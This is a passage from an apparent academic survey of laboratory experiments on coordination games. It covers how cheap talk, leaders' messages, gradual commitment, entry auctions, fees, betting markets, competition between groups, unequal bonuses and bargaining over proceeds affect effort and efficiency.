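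However, announcing "stag" and then hunting hare benefits only speakers who doubt that their partner will believe them. Let *r* be the speaker's estimate of the probability that the partner will hunt stag after hearing the announcement. Hunting stag is then worth 1,000*r* to the speaker and hunting hare 700 + 200*r*, so a speaker who is confident of being believed, with *r* above 7/8, does better to keep the promise. Aumann is right that doubters would also say "stag" and that listeners could not tell them from sincere speakers, but his objection has less force if doubters are rare or if most people would not lie for 200 points.

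Much also depends on whether the speaker chooses an action before or after sending the message. In Aumann's story, a player chooses an action and then considers what to say. Farrell's argument describes a player who speaks first and can then choose an action knowing that the partner has heard the message.

### Tests of the objection

Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested the objection in 2001 with the two games in the table. Subjects played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. Devetag and Ortmann report that the two games had the same outcomes without communication. When both players could send messages, communication improved efficiency less in Aumann's kind of game than in the other, as the objection predicts.

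Aumann's kind of game gives doubters a reason to lie, but it also requires more confidence in the partner (87.5% instead of 80%), so equally honest messages might still have less effect in it. The matching results without messages only partly ease this concern. If people hunt hare in both games when they cannot talk, those results would not show the effect of a small difference in required confidence.

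Gary Charness's experiment, published in 2000, fits the distinction about timing. One player in each pair sent a message. When senders wrote the message before choosing an action, most pairs reached the efficient outcome, even though senders stood to gain if their partners hunted stag. When senders had to choose an action first, messages were much less effective. Devetag and Ortmann count the experiment as support for Aumann, but it supports him only for speakers who have already decided what to do. People who are about to hunt together usually talk before they decide, so the result for messages written before the choice probably matters more in practice.

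### One message or two

Cooper and his co-authors showed in 1992 that talk could have a large effect when nobody had a reason to lie. Without messages, no pair in the last eleven rounds of their stag hunt reached the efficient outcome. The share rose to 53% when one player in each pair could announce a choice, and to 91% when both could.

A second message can matter even though one is enough to announce a plan to hunt stag. A speaker who announces "stag" and hears nothing back has to guess whether the listener was convinced. The listener knows this, and may wonder whether the speaker will lose their nerve. If both players in a pair hunt stag equally often and independently, the 53% success rate with one-way messages means that each does so about 73% of the time, close to but below the 80% that makes stag worthwhile. On the same assumptions, the 91% success rate with two-way messages means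 that each does so about 95% of the time, well above that threshold.

Cooper and his co-authors found in 1989 that one-way messages worked better than two-way messages in a game where each player prefers a different equilibrium. When both players send messages in such a game, each may announce their own favourite, leaving them no closer to agreement. In a stag hunt, by contrast, both players want the same equilibrium, so the second message can only confirm the first.

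Some of the remaining failures come from doubts about honesty. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked all players in a classic coordination game with cheap talk to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent compared with talk alone. Senders' messages became more truthful, their actions became more efficient, and receivers trusted the messages more. The oath changed no payoffs and breaking it carried no penalty, so the effect must have come from people's own sense of obligation and their expectations about how signing would affect others, which the experiment does not separate.

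### Words and past deeds

A partner's record may also help predict what they will do next, and it is harder to fake than a promise. John Duffy and Nick Feltovich compared the two in a 2002 experiment, in which subjects with changing partners either heard what their partner intended to do or saw what that partner had done in the previous round.

Devetag and Ortmann summarise the result for games with credible talk as words speaking louder than deeds. The payoffs make this plausible. Somebody who hunted hare in the last round may have done so only because the previous partner seemed likely to hunt hare, so that choice is weak evidence of what they will do with a new partner who also wants to hunt stag. An announcement is about the present game, and nobody has a reason to make a false one in a stag hunt where a hare hunter earns the same whatever the partner does. Where players do gain by misleading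 each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma, past deeds are probably the better guide.

In a later experiment, Duffy and Feltovich gave subjects both kinds of information, so a player could see whether a partner had kept to an earlier announcement. Subjects were mostly honest to begin with. Coordination was already high, and the risk of being caught lying improved it further.

### Talk in larger groups

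In a group minimum-effort game, a player has to trust every other player's promise rather than one partner's, because a single broken promise is enough to waste the others' effort. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann tested cheap talk in 2007 with groups of nine, using the payoff tables from the 1990 minimum game and the 1991 median game. Before each of eight rounds, every player announced an effort level, and everyone saw the distribution of announcements without names.

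Devetag and Ortmann (the same Ortmann) stress that these minimal messages helped groups start at the efficient equilibrium and converge on it quickly. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, stress that players still found coordination difficult. They worked out from the reported earnings that all nine players chose 7 in every round in only one of the eight minimum-game sessions. Both accounts can be right, because a group can fall short of perfect play over eight rounds and still earn far more than a group without messages whose effort falls to 1.

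How much talk helps depends on the payoff rule. Suppose all nine players announce 7 and each keeps their word with probability 0.7. The chance that all eight others join a player who chooses 7 is about 6%, so 7 is a poor choice in the minimum game. For it to be the better choice, each of the others would have to be about 92% likely to keep their word. In the median game, the median is 7 if at least four of the eight others also choose 7, which has a probability of about 94%.

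If eight people in a large group announce 7 and one announces 2, everybody learns that high effort would be wasted before anyone loses money on it, which a single message could not achieve. Over several rounds, the cautious member also sees eight other people asking for 7. The benefit depends on people using the messages, and later experiments by Manzini, Sadrieh and Vriend and by Kriss, Blume and Weber found that it is sensitive to how clear the messages are and what they cost. Even a small charge creates a new problem because each player would prefer that somebody else paid to send a message.

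### Advice that everybody hears

Communication can also come from people outside the group. Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher organised a minimum-effort game into generations. Eight people played ten rounds with the 1990 payoffs, then each wrote advice in their own words for a successor in the next group. Players earned their own winnings plus their successor's, so they had a financial reason to give good advice.

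Advice from all eight predecessors led later generations to the efficient equilibrium when every player received it and an experimenter also read it aloud. When the players knew they had all received the same sheet of advice but nobody read it aloud, they still found efficient coordination difficult.

This is a surprisingly large effect for so small a change, since in both cases everybody had the same words in front of them and knew that the others did. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Printed advice comes close, but a player may still doubt that everyone has read it. Suppose a player thinks each of the seven others is 90% likely to read the advice and act on it. The chance that all seven do is about 48%, just short of the 50% that makes effort 7 worth choosing. At 95% each, the chance rises to 70%. Reading the advice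 aloud could therefore change the player's decision by removing only a little doubt about each of the others.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit delivered an instruction from the experimenter, which they call an assignment, in the same two ways. Their 210 students in Auckland played a minimum-effort game with seven effort levels, in which raising one's own effort by one level cost half of what a one-level rise in the group's minimum earned. The non-binding assignment told them to choose the highest level. In groups that stayed together, it overcame coordination failure as long as an experimenter read it aloud as well as handing it out. The bonus experiments of 2006 lacked this sort of public cue with payoffs unchanged, and the result suggests that a signal can work without added money.

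The same assignment failed in groups whose members changed every round, and only a performance bonus solved the problem. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit compare these groups to temporary staff, such as extra postal workers at Christmas. Once a fixed group has followed the instruction, its members have evidence that the group will follow it again. Members of a newly mixed group lack that evidence, and a player who met one disobedient stranger in the last round has some reason to expect another.

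Instructions work better in pairs than in larger groups. In a 1992 experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, 98% of pairs reached the efficient equilibrium when the experimenter told them to, but the game had no conflict between the efficient choice and the safe one. Bangun and co-authors then ran a game with such a conflict. Two players who took the risk got 8 each, a player who took it alone got 1, and the safe action always paid 5. More than 90% of pairs followed the advice to take the risk, whether or not the advice was fully common knowledge. Taking the risk in that game requires only 57% confidence in one other person, far less than an eight-person group needs in each of its members. Devetag and Ortmann suspect that how the advice was delivered mattered less there than in the generations experiment because the task was simpler.

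### Managers who talk and managers who pay

Brandts and Cooper returned to the turnaround game in *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007). As before, four employees first played with a low bonus and fell into coordination failure. This time a subject played the manager and earned the firm's profit. To revive the firm, managers could raise the bonus and, in some treatments, also write messages to the employees.

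Communication and higher bonuses both helped, but communication was more effective and much cheaper. In the turnaround game of the earlier experiments, a firm whose employees all choose 40 earns 1,540 a round at a bonus of 6 and 900 at a bonus of 10. A manager who gets everyone to 40 by writing to them, rather than by raising the bonus from 6 to 10, earns the firm 640 more a round.

Managers could write what they liked, so Brandts and Cooper classified the messages and looked for those that preceded a recovery. The most effective ones asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it, and implied that the employees were well paid. A specific number gives employees a common target, so that some don't try 20 while others try 40. Pointing out the shared gain gives each employee a reason to think the other three will also see the point of moving. Mentioning pay may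 encourage employees to return a favour, or simply draw attention to a bonus they had not thought much about.

The ranking of messages is less secure than the overall comparison because Brandts and Cooper controlled which managers could communicate but not what they wrote. Managers who write clear requests may also set bonuses more sensibly, or keep asking for longer when the first attempt fails. Employees' early responses will also have influenced what managers wrote next. Measuring the effect of each sentence would require an experiment with scripted messages.

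Cooper asked in 2006 whether professional managers are better than students at bringing firms out of coordination failure. Executive MBA students with management experience and undergraduates both took the manager's role. Both groups were able to revive firms, but the experienced managers did so faster. This suggests that studies using undergraduates as managers, if anything, understate how quickly a good leader can revive a firm. Devetag and Ortmann, who complain that researchers in this field have paid little attention to the world outside the laboratory, name Cooper's study as an exception.

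A leader's reputation is a poor guide to their ability to coordinate a group, because the reputation depends on the group's size. Weber, Camerer and colleagues had one member of each group speak to the others after two rounds of a game like the minimum-effort game. The speeches did not produce high effort in large groups. Subjects tended to blame the leaders for this and to credit leaders of small groups with success, although small groups coordinate well without a leader. An organisation that replaces managers after every failure to coordinate may also be blaming them for the effect of group size.

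### Choosing the leader

Leaders chosen by the group may have more influence than leaders picked by the experimenter. Brandts, Cooper and Roberto Weber compared the two in the turnaround game in 2015. All of their interventions moved groups towards better equilibria, and messages from leaders again did more than higher incentives. Elected leaders improved their group's results significantly more than randomly selected ones. Nearly every group with both an elected leader and higher incentives reached full efficiency.

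Brandts, Cooper and Weber attribute the advantage of elected leaders to their messages, because they sent more that were relevant to performance. This may be because elections pick people who are better at the job, or because being elected encourages an ordinary person to take it more seriously. All the members also witness the election together. When they elect somebody who promises to lead the group to 40, each member learns that others want to get there too, before the leader sends any messages.

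### Suggestions and examples in a harder game

Having somebody in charge does not fully explain the success of these leaders. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, tested simple forms of leadership in groups of four in Nottingham. They used the turnaround game with the bonus fixed at 6, where an employee needs 83% confidence that all three others will move up. The computer picked each group's leader at random. In some groups the leader suggested an effort level, then was free to choose any level at the same time as the others. In other groups the leader set an example by choosing first while the others watched.

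A leader's example should reassure followers more than a suggestion does. If *F* is the probability that any one colleague will choose at least 40, a follower who has only heard a suggestion needs three uncertain colleagues to do so, which has probability *F*³. Once the follower has seen the leader choose 40, only two are uncertain and the probability is *F*². This lowers the confidence needed in each colleague only from 94% to 91%, and the leader takes a large risk to achieve it.

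Some groups got a leader only after ten rounds without one, by which time most had failed. Of the 27 failed groups that then got a leader of either kind, none had recovered ten rounds later. Average effort rose when the leaders appeared, by more than the restart alone would explain, and then fell. Leaders helped somewhat more when they were there from the start. Nine of 28 such groups had a minimum above 0 in the tenth round, compared with three of 35 groups without leaders. Ten rounds after the experimenters removed the leaders, only five of the 28 still had a positive minimum.

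Dong and colleagues asked every follower in advance how they would respond to each possible choice or suggestion by the leader, which let them explain why some groups failed despite having a leader. Most followers would either match the leader or choose 0 whatever the leader did. In failed groups whose leader could only make suggestions, about 30% of followers would have ignored a suggestion of 40 in the first round with a leader, and about 75% would have done so by the tenth. If each of three followers has a 30% chance of being unresponsive, the chance that all three respond is about 34%, well below the 83% a leader needs for choosing 40 to earn as much on average as choosing 0. Given the followers they had, leaders earned most on average by choosing 0.

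The leaders were partly to blame. In groups that had a leader from the start, leaders who could only make suggestions proposed an average effort of 30 in the first round but chose 21 on average themselves, while their followers chose 25. Leaders who suggested a positive effort chose less than they had suggested about 44% of the time. This is Aumann's problem in a larger group, since a leader who intends to choose 10 still earns more if everyone else aims for 40. Leaders who went first could not suggest more than they chose, and followers responded more strongly to them. But they were also more careful, and chose lower efforts than the talking leaders suggested. The two kinds of leadership were about equally ineffective. Groups with leaders averaged 191 points a round and groups without them 183, both less than the 200 that anyone could have earned by always choosing 0.

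Similarly simple forms of leadership have worked better in other experiments. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt found that leading by example raised effort in a significant number of groups, though few reached the maximum, and Sahin, Eckel and Komai found gains of similar size from examples and from suggestions. The payoffs in these experiments were more favourable than those in Nottingham, but this can't fully explain the Nottingham failures, because Brandts, Cooper and Weber also started from the turnaround game at a bonus of 6 and found that leaders' messages worked. Their leaders could write freely, whereas a leader who can only send the number 40 can set a target but cannot explain why the others will follow it. This comparison across laboratories is only suggestive, but it fits the evidence on which of the managers' messages worked.

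### Making promises binding step by step

Leaders and speakers risk little by talking, but other players can easily doubt what they say. Committing early is more convincing but puts whoever does it at risk. Some procedures spread that risk by letting everyone commit a little at a time.

*Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2011) tested whether players coordinate better when they can see others' choices in real time. When players could see everyone's choices, almost all groups coordinated on the efficient equilibrium. In a circle where players could see only their immediate neighbours' choices, groups coordinated no better than with no live view. A player who can see the whole group can try 7, wait for the others, and go back down if they do not follow. A player who can see only two neighbours does not know what the others are choosing,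 and any of them could lower the minimum.

If players can change their live choices until the last instant, then in theory everything they show before then is cheap talk, and in that instant they are back in the original game. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, designed a procedure for the minimum-effort game that removes this weakness. Players post the effort they intend to choose, and everybody sees it. Opportunities to revise come at random times before a deadline, and whatever a player has posted when time runs out is their actual choice. An early post is little more than a statement of intent, because the player will almost certainly get another chance to change it. As the deadline approaches, the post becomes more likely to stand, so players gradually become committed to their posted effort.

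The 1992 stag hunt shows why this can rule out the bad equilibrium. Suppose both players have posted hare and one gets a chance to switch. If the partner later gets a chance and sees stag posted, the partner's best reply is to post stag. Assuming the first player cannot switch back, switching therefore pays 1,000 if the partner gets another chance and 0 if not, which beats the safe 800 as long as the partner is at least 80% likely to get one. If chances arrive at random at a steady rate, this holds when the partner can expect at least 1.6 more of them before the deadline (at 1.6, the probability of getting none is *e* to the power −1.6, or about 20%). So with enough time left, two players who reason this way do not both stay at hare. Being able to switch back only makes leading safer, and once both have posted stag, neither gains by leaving. Avoyan and Ramos show that, in theory, only the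 efficient outcome survives in the minimum-effort game with their procedure, whereas all seven equilibria remain possible with ordinary talk.

In Avoyan and Ramos's experiment, the commitment procedure significantly increased subjects' payoffs and produced more efficient play than several forms of nonbinding communication. Because players in those other treatments could also communicate, the extra efficiency reflects the effect of commitment. Avoyan and Ramos also varied the procedure to find which of its features the gains depend on.

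Gradual commitment should also make group size matter less. With the 1990 payoffs, a player who moves from 1 to 7 needs to be 50% sure that all the others will follow. In a pair, that requires the partner to expect about 0.7 further chances to revise. In a group of fifteen, each of the other fourteen must be about 95% likely to get another chance, which takes only about three expected chances each. In the ordinary game, the same 95% is a guess about whether each person will take the risk, but here it depends mostly on how much time is left. The calculation assumes that everyone who gets a chance uses it to move up, but someone whose turn comes late will hesitate if several others have yet to move. A person like the followers in Nottingham who chose 0 whatever the leader did would still keep the group's minimum at 0. But the others would see that choice on the screen, and most of them would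 get a chance to lower their own before they lost any money.

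## Entry prices, competition and sharing rules

Talk and gradual commitment change what players expect of one another, but not the rules for taking part or sharing the proceeds. Other experimenters changed those rules by charging people to play, making groups compete, or letting members divide their joint earnings according to effort. Some of these rules work only if the organiser can check each person's effort or turn people away, while others need only a record of how the group did.

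### Paying for a place

In an earlier median game experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, every group of nine stayed at the median of its first round. For *Asset markets as an equilibrium selection mechanism* (1993), they had a larger group of people bid for the nine places in the game. The price rose until only nine bidders remained, and each paid the amount at which the last loser had dropped out. Kogan, Kwasnica and Weber report in *Coordination in the Presence of Asset Markets* that the winners always coordinated on the efficient equilibrium. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia note in *Bidding with money or action plans?* (2016) that the price also predicted the outcome exactly and that no winners lost money.

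With the 1991 payoffs, a joint choice of 7 earns each player $1.30, a joint 6 earns $1.20 and a joint 5 earns $1.10. Suppose a place costs $1.15. Someone who expects a median of 5 or less would expect to lose money and should drop out, so anyone who pays presumably expects a median of 6 or 7 and will choose accordingly. All nine winners know the price and can draw this conclusion about one another. Game theorists call this forward induction, which means inferring people's intentions from what they have already given up. The auction also changes who plays, because the most pessimistic bidders drop out first.

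Forward induction does not explain why the price rises so high. If everybody expects a median of 4, bidding stops at $1.00, the winners choose 4, and they break even as expected. Crawford and Bruno Broseta made this point in 1998 and added learning to the explanation. The optimistic bidders who win places produce a better median than nine people chosen at random would, which raises the bids in the next round. Kim (1994), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication*, reached the observed equilibria with a model of a population whose members keep switching to the best reply.

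The organiser of such an auction never has to observe anyone's effort, but must have more candidates than places and be able to keep out people who do not pay.

### Fees and the avoidance of losses

Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, replaced the auction with a fee. Their subjects first settled on inefficient equilibria, and the fee then made those equilibria lose money. Coordination improved when subjects could avoid the fee by staying out, as forward induction predicts. But it also improved when everybody had to pay, which forward induction does not explain, because paying a compulsory fee does not reveal what a player expects to earn.

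In standard theory, a compulsory fee should not affect choices, because it lowers every payoff by the same amount and leaves every best reply unchanged. If the fee in the median game is $1.05, each player loses 5 cents when everyone chooses 4 and gains 5 cents when everyone chooses 5. Choosing 3 or less loses money whatever the median is. Cachon and Camerer suggest that people expect one another to avoid choices that always lose money, and call this loss avoidance. It differs from a personal dislike of losses because it is a way of guessing what the other players will do.

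Loss avoidance seems to be weaker in the minimum-effort game. According to Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, Cachon and Camerer's fee improved coordination there only when subjects could also stay out. The 1990 payoffs may explain this. With a fee of 75 cents, effort 1 always loses 5 cents. Effort 2 gains 5 cents if everybody else chooses at least 2, but loses 15 cents if anyone chooses 1. So a player still needs 50% confidence that every other member will avoid the sure loss, whereas in the median game only most of them need to avoid it.

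Rydval and Ortmann tested the effect of losses in stag hunts that no one could opt out of. In one game, each player got 80 Czech korunas (about 30 to the dollar) if both chose stag, a player who chose stag alone got 10, and hare always paid 50. Subtracting 60 from every payoff meant that hare always lost 10 and choosing stag alone lost 50. The share of subjects choosing stag rose from 48% to 58%. When the experimenters tripled the stakes, so that hare lost 30 and choosing stag alone lost 150, the share was 47.5%, the same as in the tripled game without losses. Rydval and Ortmann think the fear of a large loss cancelled the benefit of making hare a certain loss.

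Their subjects played without feedback and started with some money in hand, so the threat of loss was milder than a real fee would be. Even so, a shift of ten percentage points that disappears when the stakes rise is much smaller than the auction's effect. Selection and signalling probably caused most of that effect in 1993. An organiser who relies on a compulsory fee also has to know the payoffs well enough to set it between the values of the bad and good equilibria, and has to collect it from people who would rather not play.

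### Bidding for licences

Sherstyuk and colleagues tried an auction in the harder minimum-effort game. The experiment was motivated by the Russian government's 2012 allocation of mobile phone licences, in which eight companies competed for four licences by promising future investment. Groups of eight subjects competed for four places in a game with the 1990 payoffs, where effort stood for investment. The 208 subjects were in Novosibirsk and Hawaii. The table covers the first fifteen rounds, with earnings shown as a share of the maximum before any auction price is deducted.

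| How players got their places | Groups | Average minimum effort | Average effort | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody plays, in fixed groups of four | 8 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 61% |
| Lottery | 6 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 59% |
| Auction | 6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 70% |
| Highest proposed efforts win, proposals not binding | 5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 79% |
| Highest proposed efforts win, proposals binding | 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 100% |

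The auction raised minimum effort somewhat compared with groups without selection, but the evidence for this gain was weak (p = 0.09). Winners paid 112 points on average for a game that earned them 91. At that price, a winner makes a profit only if the group's minimum is 6 or 7. Unlike in the median game, a single winner who chooses low effort makes all the winners lose money. Losses shrank to about 14 points among subjects who had already played under another rule.

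When proposals were binding, competition for places pushed effort to the highest level, 7. Suppose all eight people propose 4. Each has an even chance of a place worth 100 points, so each earns 50 on average. Someone who proposes 5 instead is certain of a place and earns 90. The same reasoning applies at every level below 7, and once everybody proposes 7, a lower proposal never wins a place. Sherstyuk and colleagues proved that everybody proposing 7 is the only equilibrium, and their groups reached it almost immediately.

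When winners could revise their proposals, all subjects still proposed 7 in every round, because this cost nothing and improved their chance of winning a place. As in Aumann's example, the others could learn little from such an announcement. Two of the five groups kept to their proposals and played efficiently from the start, while the other three ended up with lower and more erratic efforts.

Subjects who had played with binding proposals did no better than untrained ones when the rule changed. They had learned to propose 7 to get in, which does not require thinking about the other three players. Binding proposals also require the organiser to check each winner's effort and enforce the promise. An organiser who can do this could simply make effort 7 a condition of the licence, so a contest is useful mainly when the organiser does not know how much effort to ask for.

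### Betting on the outcome

Kogan and colleagues let players bet on their group's minimum effort. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 4 and earned $1.20, plus 40 cents times the group's minimum, minus 20 cents times their own effort. Before each of eight rounds, nine people traded four securities for about six minutes. Each security paid out only if the minimum was a different one of the four levels.

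The market made coordination worse. In groups of three, the average minimum was 3.66 without a market and 1.84 with one. In groups of six, it was 2.44 without and 1.10 with. The market might have been expected to work like the auction, since a player can show confidence by buying the security for a minimum of 4.

Part of the reason is that the securities can let a player profit from a lower minimum. In one version each security paid 10 cents. A player who held three more securities for a minimum of 3 than for a minimum of 4 would gain 30 cents in the market by lowering the group from 4 to 3, and would lose only 20 cents in the game. In another version each security paid half a cent, so a player would need a difference of more than 40 securities to profit in this way. The minimum still fell well below that of groups without a market. In rounds when the players' holdings left all four equilibria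 intact, 70% of the groups of six had a minimum of 1, compared with 33% of groups of six without a market.

Kogan and colleagues think most of the harm came through prices, which can spread pessimism more easily than optimism. A player who plans to choose 4 but has slight doubts will buy the security that pays if the minimum is 1, if its price is very low. A player who plans to choose 1 has no reason to buy the security that pays if the minimum is 4, because their own choice will make it worthless. Everyone then sees that someone has bet on a minimum of 1. The 1993 auction had the opposite bias, because pessimists could only drop out, and then they could not lower the median.

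Some participants traded securities that depended on another group's result, so the market gave them no reason to choose low in their own game. Their groups did almost as badly. Kogan and colleagues suggest that they used the prices as a guide to their own game anyway, and the prices did partly predict what these groups did. But the groups without a market did no trading at all, so the comparison cannot rule out that spending six minutes thinking about every possible failure lowers effort by itself.

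The markets did help players waste less effort above a given minimum, because prices forecast that minimum fairly well. An organiser can set up such a market without observing anyone's effort, since the securities depend only on the group's result. To get the forecast without giving group members a stake in failure, the organiser would have to stop them from trading. The experiment did not test whether hiding the prices would also protect effort.

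### Competition between groups

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, made a group's pay depend on doing better than another group, whereas Kogan and colleagues' traders could profit when their own group failed. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds of the 1990 game in fixed groups of seven. In the harshest version, members of the group with the higher minimum earned the usual amounts and the other group got nothing. If the groups tied, everybody got half the usual amount.

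In a milder version, both groups earned the usual amounts and each member of the winning group got a flat bonus of 100 pesetas, or 50 after a tie. Two controls had no competition. In one, groups learned only their own minimum, and in the other they also learned the other group's. The table gives average results.

| Condition | Groups | Effort, all rounds | Effort, round 10 | Minimum, round 1 | Minimum, round 10 |
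|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winning group gets paid | 12 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Flat bonus for the winning group | 10 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| No competition, other group's minimum known | 12 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.25 |
| No competition, only own minimum known | 6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The individual choices in the article's appendix give last-round minimums of 3.8 with winner-only pay and 1.7 in the last row, which widens the gap slightly. Learning the other group's result made no difference when no money was at stake. Players started out much the same in all four conditions, so competition stopped the usual decline rather than making them more ambitious at first.

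Competition between groups does not change the equilibria within a group, since the best reply is still to match the lowest choice in one's own group. But when only the winning group is paid, choosing 1 earns at most 35 points instead of a guaranteed 70. Losing also removes the risk of trying a higher effort, because a player who is earning nothing cannot earn less. A group's minimum rose after 51% of losses, compared with 20% of the cases in which a group without competition learned that it had the lower minimum.

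The flat bonus tests whether competition works when the safe 70 points stay in place. Competition helped, but the evidence is weaker here. After a loss, the minimum rose in 41% of cases. Average effort was higher than in the informed control (one-sided p-value of about 0.06), but the final minimum was not reliably higher.

Winner-only pay also reduced players' earnings. Based on the appendix, the competing groups' choices in the ninth round would have earned an average of 94 points per player under the ordinary rules, compared with 79 in the informed control. Because losers got nothing and tied groups got half, the competing players received about 50 on average. Two groups that both reach 7 tie in every round, and their players earn 65 points each, which is less than a person playing alone can get by making the lowest effort.

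The organiser may accept competition between groups because it raises effort and cuts the wage bill. The organiser needs to measure only each group's result, not each member's effort, but must find a second group doing comparable work. If only the winning group is paid, the organiser must also be able to refuse to pay the losing group for its work.

### Paying identical workers differently

In all these arrangements, members of the same group face the same rewards. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that the cheapest way for a manager to guarantee high effort is sometimes to pay identical workers unequally.

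Suppose two people work on a project that succeeds with probability 25% if neither makes an effort, 50% if one does and 100% if both do. Effort costs each worker 10. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds and can promise each worker a bonus for success. If the other worker makes an effort, a worker's own effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so a bonus just above 20 justifies it. If the other worker does not, effort raises the chance by only 25 points, so the bonus must exceed 40.

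With a bonus of 21 each, there are two equilibria, one in which both workers work and one in which neither does. A worker will make the effort only if more than 90% confident that the other will too, so this is a risky stag hunt. Giving both workers 41 removes the equilibrium in which neither works, at a total cost of 82. But the manager can instead give 41 to one worker and 21 to the other. The first worker then gains from working whatever the other does. The second can infer this, so 21 is enough for the second to work too. Both working is now the only equilibrium, and the total cost is 62.

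The second worker still has to trust the first to understand the offer. At a bonus of 21, a 10% doubt is enough to make effort not worthwhile. Raising the second bonus by four points, to 25, lowers the required confidence to 60%. The first worker has the same role as the first player in Hoelzemann and Li's production line.

The manager does not need to observe individual effort but must be able to set different bonuses and make both known. The method also requires that one person's effort improves the group's result even if the other does nothing. In a pure minimum-effort game, a lone worker cannot raise the minimum, so no bonus on the group's result can make high effort worthwhile when the others choose low effort.

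In 2010, Sebastian Goerg, Sebastian Kube and Ro'i Zultan reported experimental evidence that unequal rewards can raise effort in teams by making coordination easier. The effect depended strongly on how the members' efforts combined, as one would expect from Winter's argument.

### Bargaining over the proceeds

If people can see one another's efforts, they can reward individuals for what they did. Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, let groups decide for themselves how to do this. Each of five players had 60 tokens and contributed some of them to a joint fund. The fund was worth ten times the smallest contribution. In the control condition the five split it equally, so each player earned

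60 − (own contribution) + 2 × (smallest contribution).

In the other conditions, each member proposed a division of the fund and the computer picked one proposal at random. If at least three of the five members voted for it, the division was final. Otherwise they all proposed again.

Bargaining doesn't have to produce any particular division, and many equilibria are possible. But people might well divide the fund in proportion to contributions, which would change the incentives. Suppose everybody contributes 30. The fund is 300, each person gets 60, and everyone earns 90. If one person contributes 40 instead, the smallest contribution is still 30 and the fund is still 300. But that person has contributed 40 of the 160 tokens, so they get a quarter of the fund, or 75, and earn 95. The same incentive to contribute slightly more than the others exists at every common contribution between 0 and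 60, so none of them is an equilibrium.

When everyone contributes the maximum of 60, a player who drops to 50 reduces the fund from 600 to 500 and gets about 86 of it, earning 96 in total instead of 120, so full contribution is an equilibrium. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because the fund is empty and one person contributing alone cannot fill it. Baranski and colleagues therefore added a team guarantee of 150 tokens to the fund in one condition. If nobody else contributes, a person who puts in one token is the only contributor and gets all 150 under proportional sharing. Full contribution is then the only symmetric equilibrium.

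The 220 subjects at Maastricht each played ten games, with new group members every time. Efficiency is the groups' total earnings as a share of the maximum, leaving out the guarantee.

| Condition | People | Average contribution, first game | Average contribution, all games | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 45 | 34.8 | 16.8 | 43% |
| Bargaining, contributions visible | 60 | 33.0 | 37.9 | 60% |
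| Bargaining, contributions visible, guarantee of 150 | 55 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 65% |
| Bargaining, contributions hidden | 60 | 31.1 | 17.7 | 48% |

Bargaining with visible contributions stopped the decline in contributions, even though nobody could build a reputation. The guarantee raised contributions a little further, but not reliably. When members could not see who had contributed what, they could not reward contributors, and contributions fell much as they did under equal sharing.

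Efficiency was less impressive than contributions. Groups in which everybody keeps all 60 tokens reach 50% efficiency, so the equal-sharing groups did worse than if nobody had contributed. Groups with visible bargaining achieved only a fifth of the possible gain over contributing nothing. Their contributions averaged 37.9 tokens, but their efficiency implies that the smallest contribution averaged about 25, so much of what they contributed was wasted.

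Contributions started at similar levels in all four conditions and diverged only later, which suggests that people learned what a contribution was worth. Under visible bargaining, each extra token a person contributed was associated with about 1.75 more tokens from the fund. Some of this reflects differences between groups, since generous people in generous groups had larger funds to share. With equal shares, where contributing above the minimum earns nothing extra, each extra token was still associated with 0.44 more tokens from the fund.

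Baranski and colleagues conclude that the decline in contributions under equal sharing probably has less to do with strategic uncertainty than with the unfairness of paying everyone the same. Their design does not settle this, because bargaining made the division of the fund fairer but also gave purely selfish players a reason to contribute more. Either effect would raise contributions.

High contributors did the most to maintain the incentive to contribute. In the version without a guarantee, people who contributed at least the group's median offered each other member about 1.8 more tokens for every token that member had contributed, while people below the median offered about 1.3. Low contributors also kept more for themselves. High contributors wrote about 70% of all proposals and 75% of the approved ones, so voters favoured them only slightly.

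Baranski and colleagues then asked whether groups would endorse high contributors as proposers. After contributing, 70 new subjects could endorse any members, and more endorsements gave a member a better chance of having their proposal chosen. Average contributions were slightly lower than without endorsements. Over the last five games, contributions averaged 52 tokens in three of the six sessions and fell to about 19 in the other three. Endorsements in the first five games had followed contributions most closely in the three sessions with high contributions. With only six sessions, it is hard to tell whether endorsing high contributors raised contributions or whether more cooperative subjects both contributed more and endorsed high contributors.

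A fixed rule worked better. When 60 other subjects had a chance of proposing in proportion to their contributions, the average was 41.8 tokens, compared with 37.9 when everyone had an equal chance. The organiser of such a scheme does not have to judge anyone's work, but all members must be able to see one another's contributions accurately, the proceeds must be divisible afterwards, and the organiser must hold the minority to the majority's decision.

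### Institutions that members form themselves

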